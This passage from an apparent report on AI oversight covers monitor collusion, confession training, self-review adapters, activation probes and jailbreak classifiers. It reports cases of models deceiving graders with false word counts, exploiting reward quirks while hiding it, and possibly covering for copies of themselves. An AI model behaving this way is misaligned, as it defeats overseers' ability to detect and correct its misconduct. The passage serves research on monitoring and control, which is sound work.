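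Human reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic reported in August that its staff had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training tasks, so the flaws stayed in training longer than they should have.

### Deliberate cover-up

Khullar and colleagues note that some researchers expect powerful models to collude, for instance by not reporting an act once they infer that a copy committed it. Leniency also makes models less likely to report such acts, even models that are very unlikely to be scheming. A monitor's failure to report a copy is therefore weak evidence of collusion, and a developer who has ruled out collusion still has to deal with leniency.

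AI control research aims to use models safely even if they are working against their developers. Researchers in the field have studied protocols in which an untrusted model monitors a copy of itself under additional checks. The four incidents give little evidence about what a copy would have reported, because no copy was monitoring the models involved.

### Training a model to report its own violations

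A developer can also train the model to report on itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. It works like this:

1. The model answers the user as usual.
2. A system message asks it for a report on that answer.
3. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.
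4. During training, a separate judge rewards the report only for honesty. The report has no effect on the reward for the main answer.

The model therefore loses nothing by admitting that it cheated. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote false word counts after its sentences to mislead the grader, then admitted in its confession that it had not followed the instruction.

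In tests designed to bring out bad behaviour, the chance that the model broke an instruction and failed to confess averaged 4.4 per cent. The share of violations that went unreported was higher. If the model had broken instructions in a fifth of the tests, for example, it would have failed to report 22 per cent of its violations.

OpenAI also trained a model with a weak judge that the model could fool. The model learned to cheat in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it confessed to nearly all its violations. OpenAI thinks this is because telling the truth is easier than inventing a consistent story.

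Most violations that confessions missed came from genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake that the model hadn't noticed. This limits how much confessions can help with biased reasoning, because a model that has convinced itself that its target is simulated might honestly report that it did nothing wrong. Confessions also come after a violation, so they can't prevent it. OpenAI describes the method as a proof of concept.

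#### Honesty that training leaves to chance

A model's willingness to admit failure can vary widely between training runs if training does not reward it. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small Qwen model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, using the same procedure but different random choices, and rewarded only correct solutions. Across the runs, the model solved 34 to 49 per cent of the puzzles but admitted 26 to 90 per cent of its failures.

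Even a change in how the computer rounded its calculations could make the model more or less likely to admit failure. Feng and colleagues made admissions much more consistent by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour when it failed. Most of their experiments used small models, but the result is a good reason to test honesty after every training run rather than assume it carries over from an earlier version.

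Asking a model to predict its own behaviour works even less well. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read a description of a situation and said how they would behave in it. Their answers had a correlation of only 0.04 with what they did, and understated harmful behaviour. Their answers about AI assistants in general predicted their behaviour slightly better, at 0.16, so the models apparently had little special knowledge of themselves.

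#### A reviewer inside the same model

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that self-monitoring can have an advantage over outside monitoring. It tested a Llama model with 70 billion weights that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in its reward system and never to admit it. For example, the model might add a country's population to an answer because it had learned that its reward system rewarded this. An outsider has no way of knowing that this is cheating.

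Dietz and colleagues added an adapter that gives the model a second persona, which reviews the model's answer with access to its internal activations. The adapter switches on only after the model has answered, so it can't change the model's ordinary behaviour.

| Reviewer | Cheating answers caught | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
| The original Llama model, from outside | 46.1% | 98.3% |
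| The model with the best adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The comparison with the outside model is not quite fair, because only the adapter was trained to review answers. But in some reviews the second persona named the invented quirk that the model had exploited. The original Llama model could not have known about that quirk, and the adapter's training examples included none of these quirks. A model can therefore hold information about its own misconduct that an outside monitor lacks, and the right training can get the model to disclose it. It is less clear whether this would work on misconduct that a model developed by itself, since the researchers deliberately put the behaviour in this one.

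### Detectors that read the model's activations

A probe, the simple kind of classifier that detected lies in the *Among Us* experiments, reads a model's activations without asking the model anything. A linear probe computes

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

where *h* is the activation at a chosen point in the model, and *w* and *b* are numbers learned from labelled examples. The probe flags the text when the score passes a threshold. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a model holds and where. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), they have since adapted them to detect high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent, often earlier and more cheaply than classifiers that read text.

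A monitor can save computation by reusing work that the model has already done. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes detected jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the model's size, with almost no extra computation. Retraining the model's final layer as a detector worked even better, outperforming separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size.

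*Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system Anthropic has built to protect against jailbreaks. A probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The whole system adds only about 1 per cent to the cost of running the model, because the classifier runs only on the exchanges the probe passes on. For example, if the classifier costs half as much to run as the model and the probe sends it 2 per cent of exchanges, it adds 0.5 × 0.02, or 1 per cent, to the average cost.

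The probe has to flag liberally, because the classifier checks only what the probe flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that in more than 1,700 hours of testing, no red-teamer found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that reliably drew detailed answers to all the dangerous questions in the test.

Anthropic found that probes and text classifiers each caught things the other missed. A second copy of the model may not provide this kind of independence. Anthropic also argues that a model's internal activations would be harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final answer.

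These systems mainly look for misuse by people. Developers have many examples of that, but far fewer of serious misconduct by a model itself. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) found that a probe can learn from very few bad examples if there are plenty of normal ones. But one of its main tests was spam detection, which is an easy concept for a modern model, so the result does not guarantee that a probe would recognise a new and complex kind of misconduct. A probe also can't find what the model does not represent, so it may miss the same harms the model misses.

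Mythos 5's activations may have contained information missing from its written reasoning. Anthropic examined 234 actions in which that reasoning described the model's surroundings as simulated. It used a tool that turns activations into written descriptions, and in 44 cases (19 per cent) the description indicated that the surroundings were real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the tool's output is sometimes fabricated.
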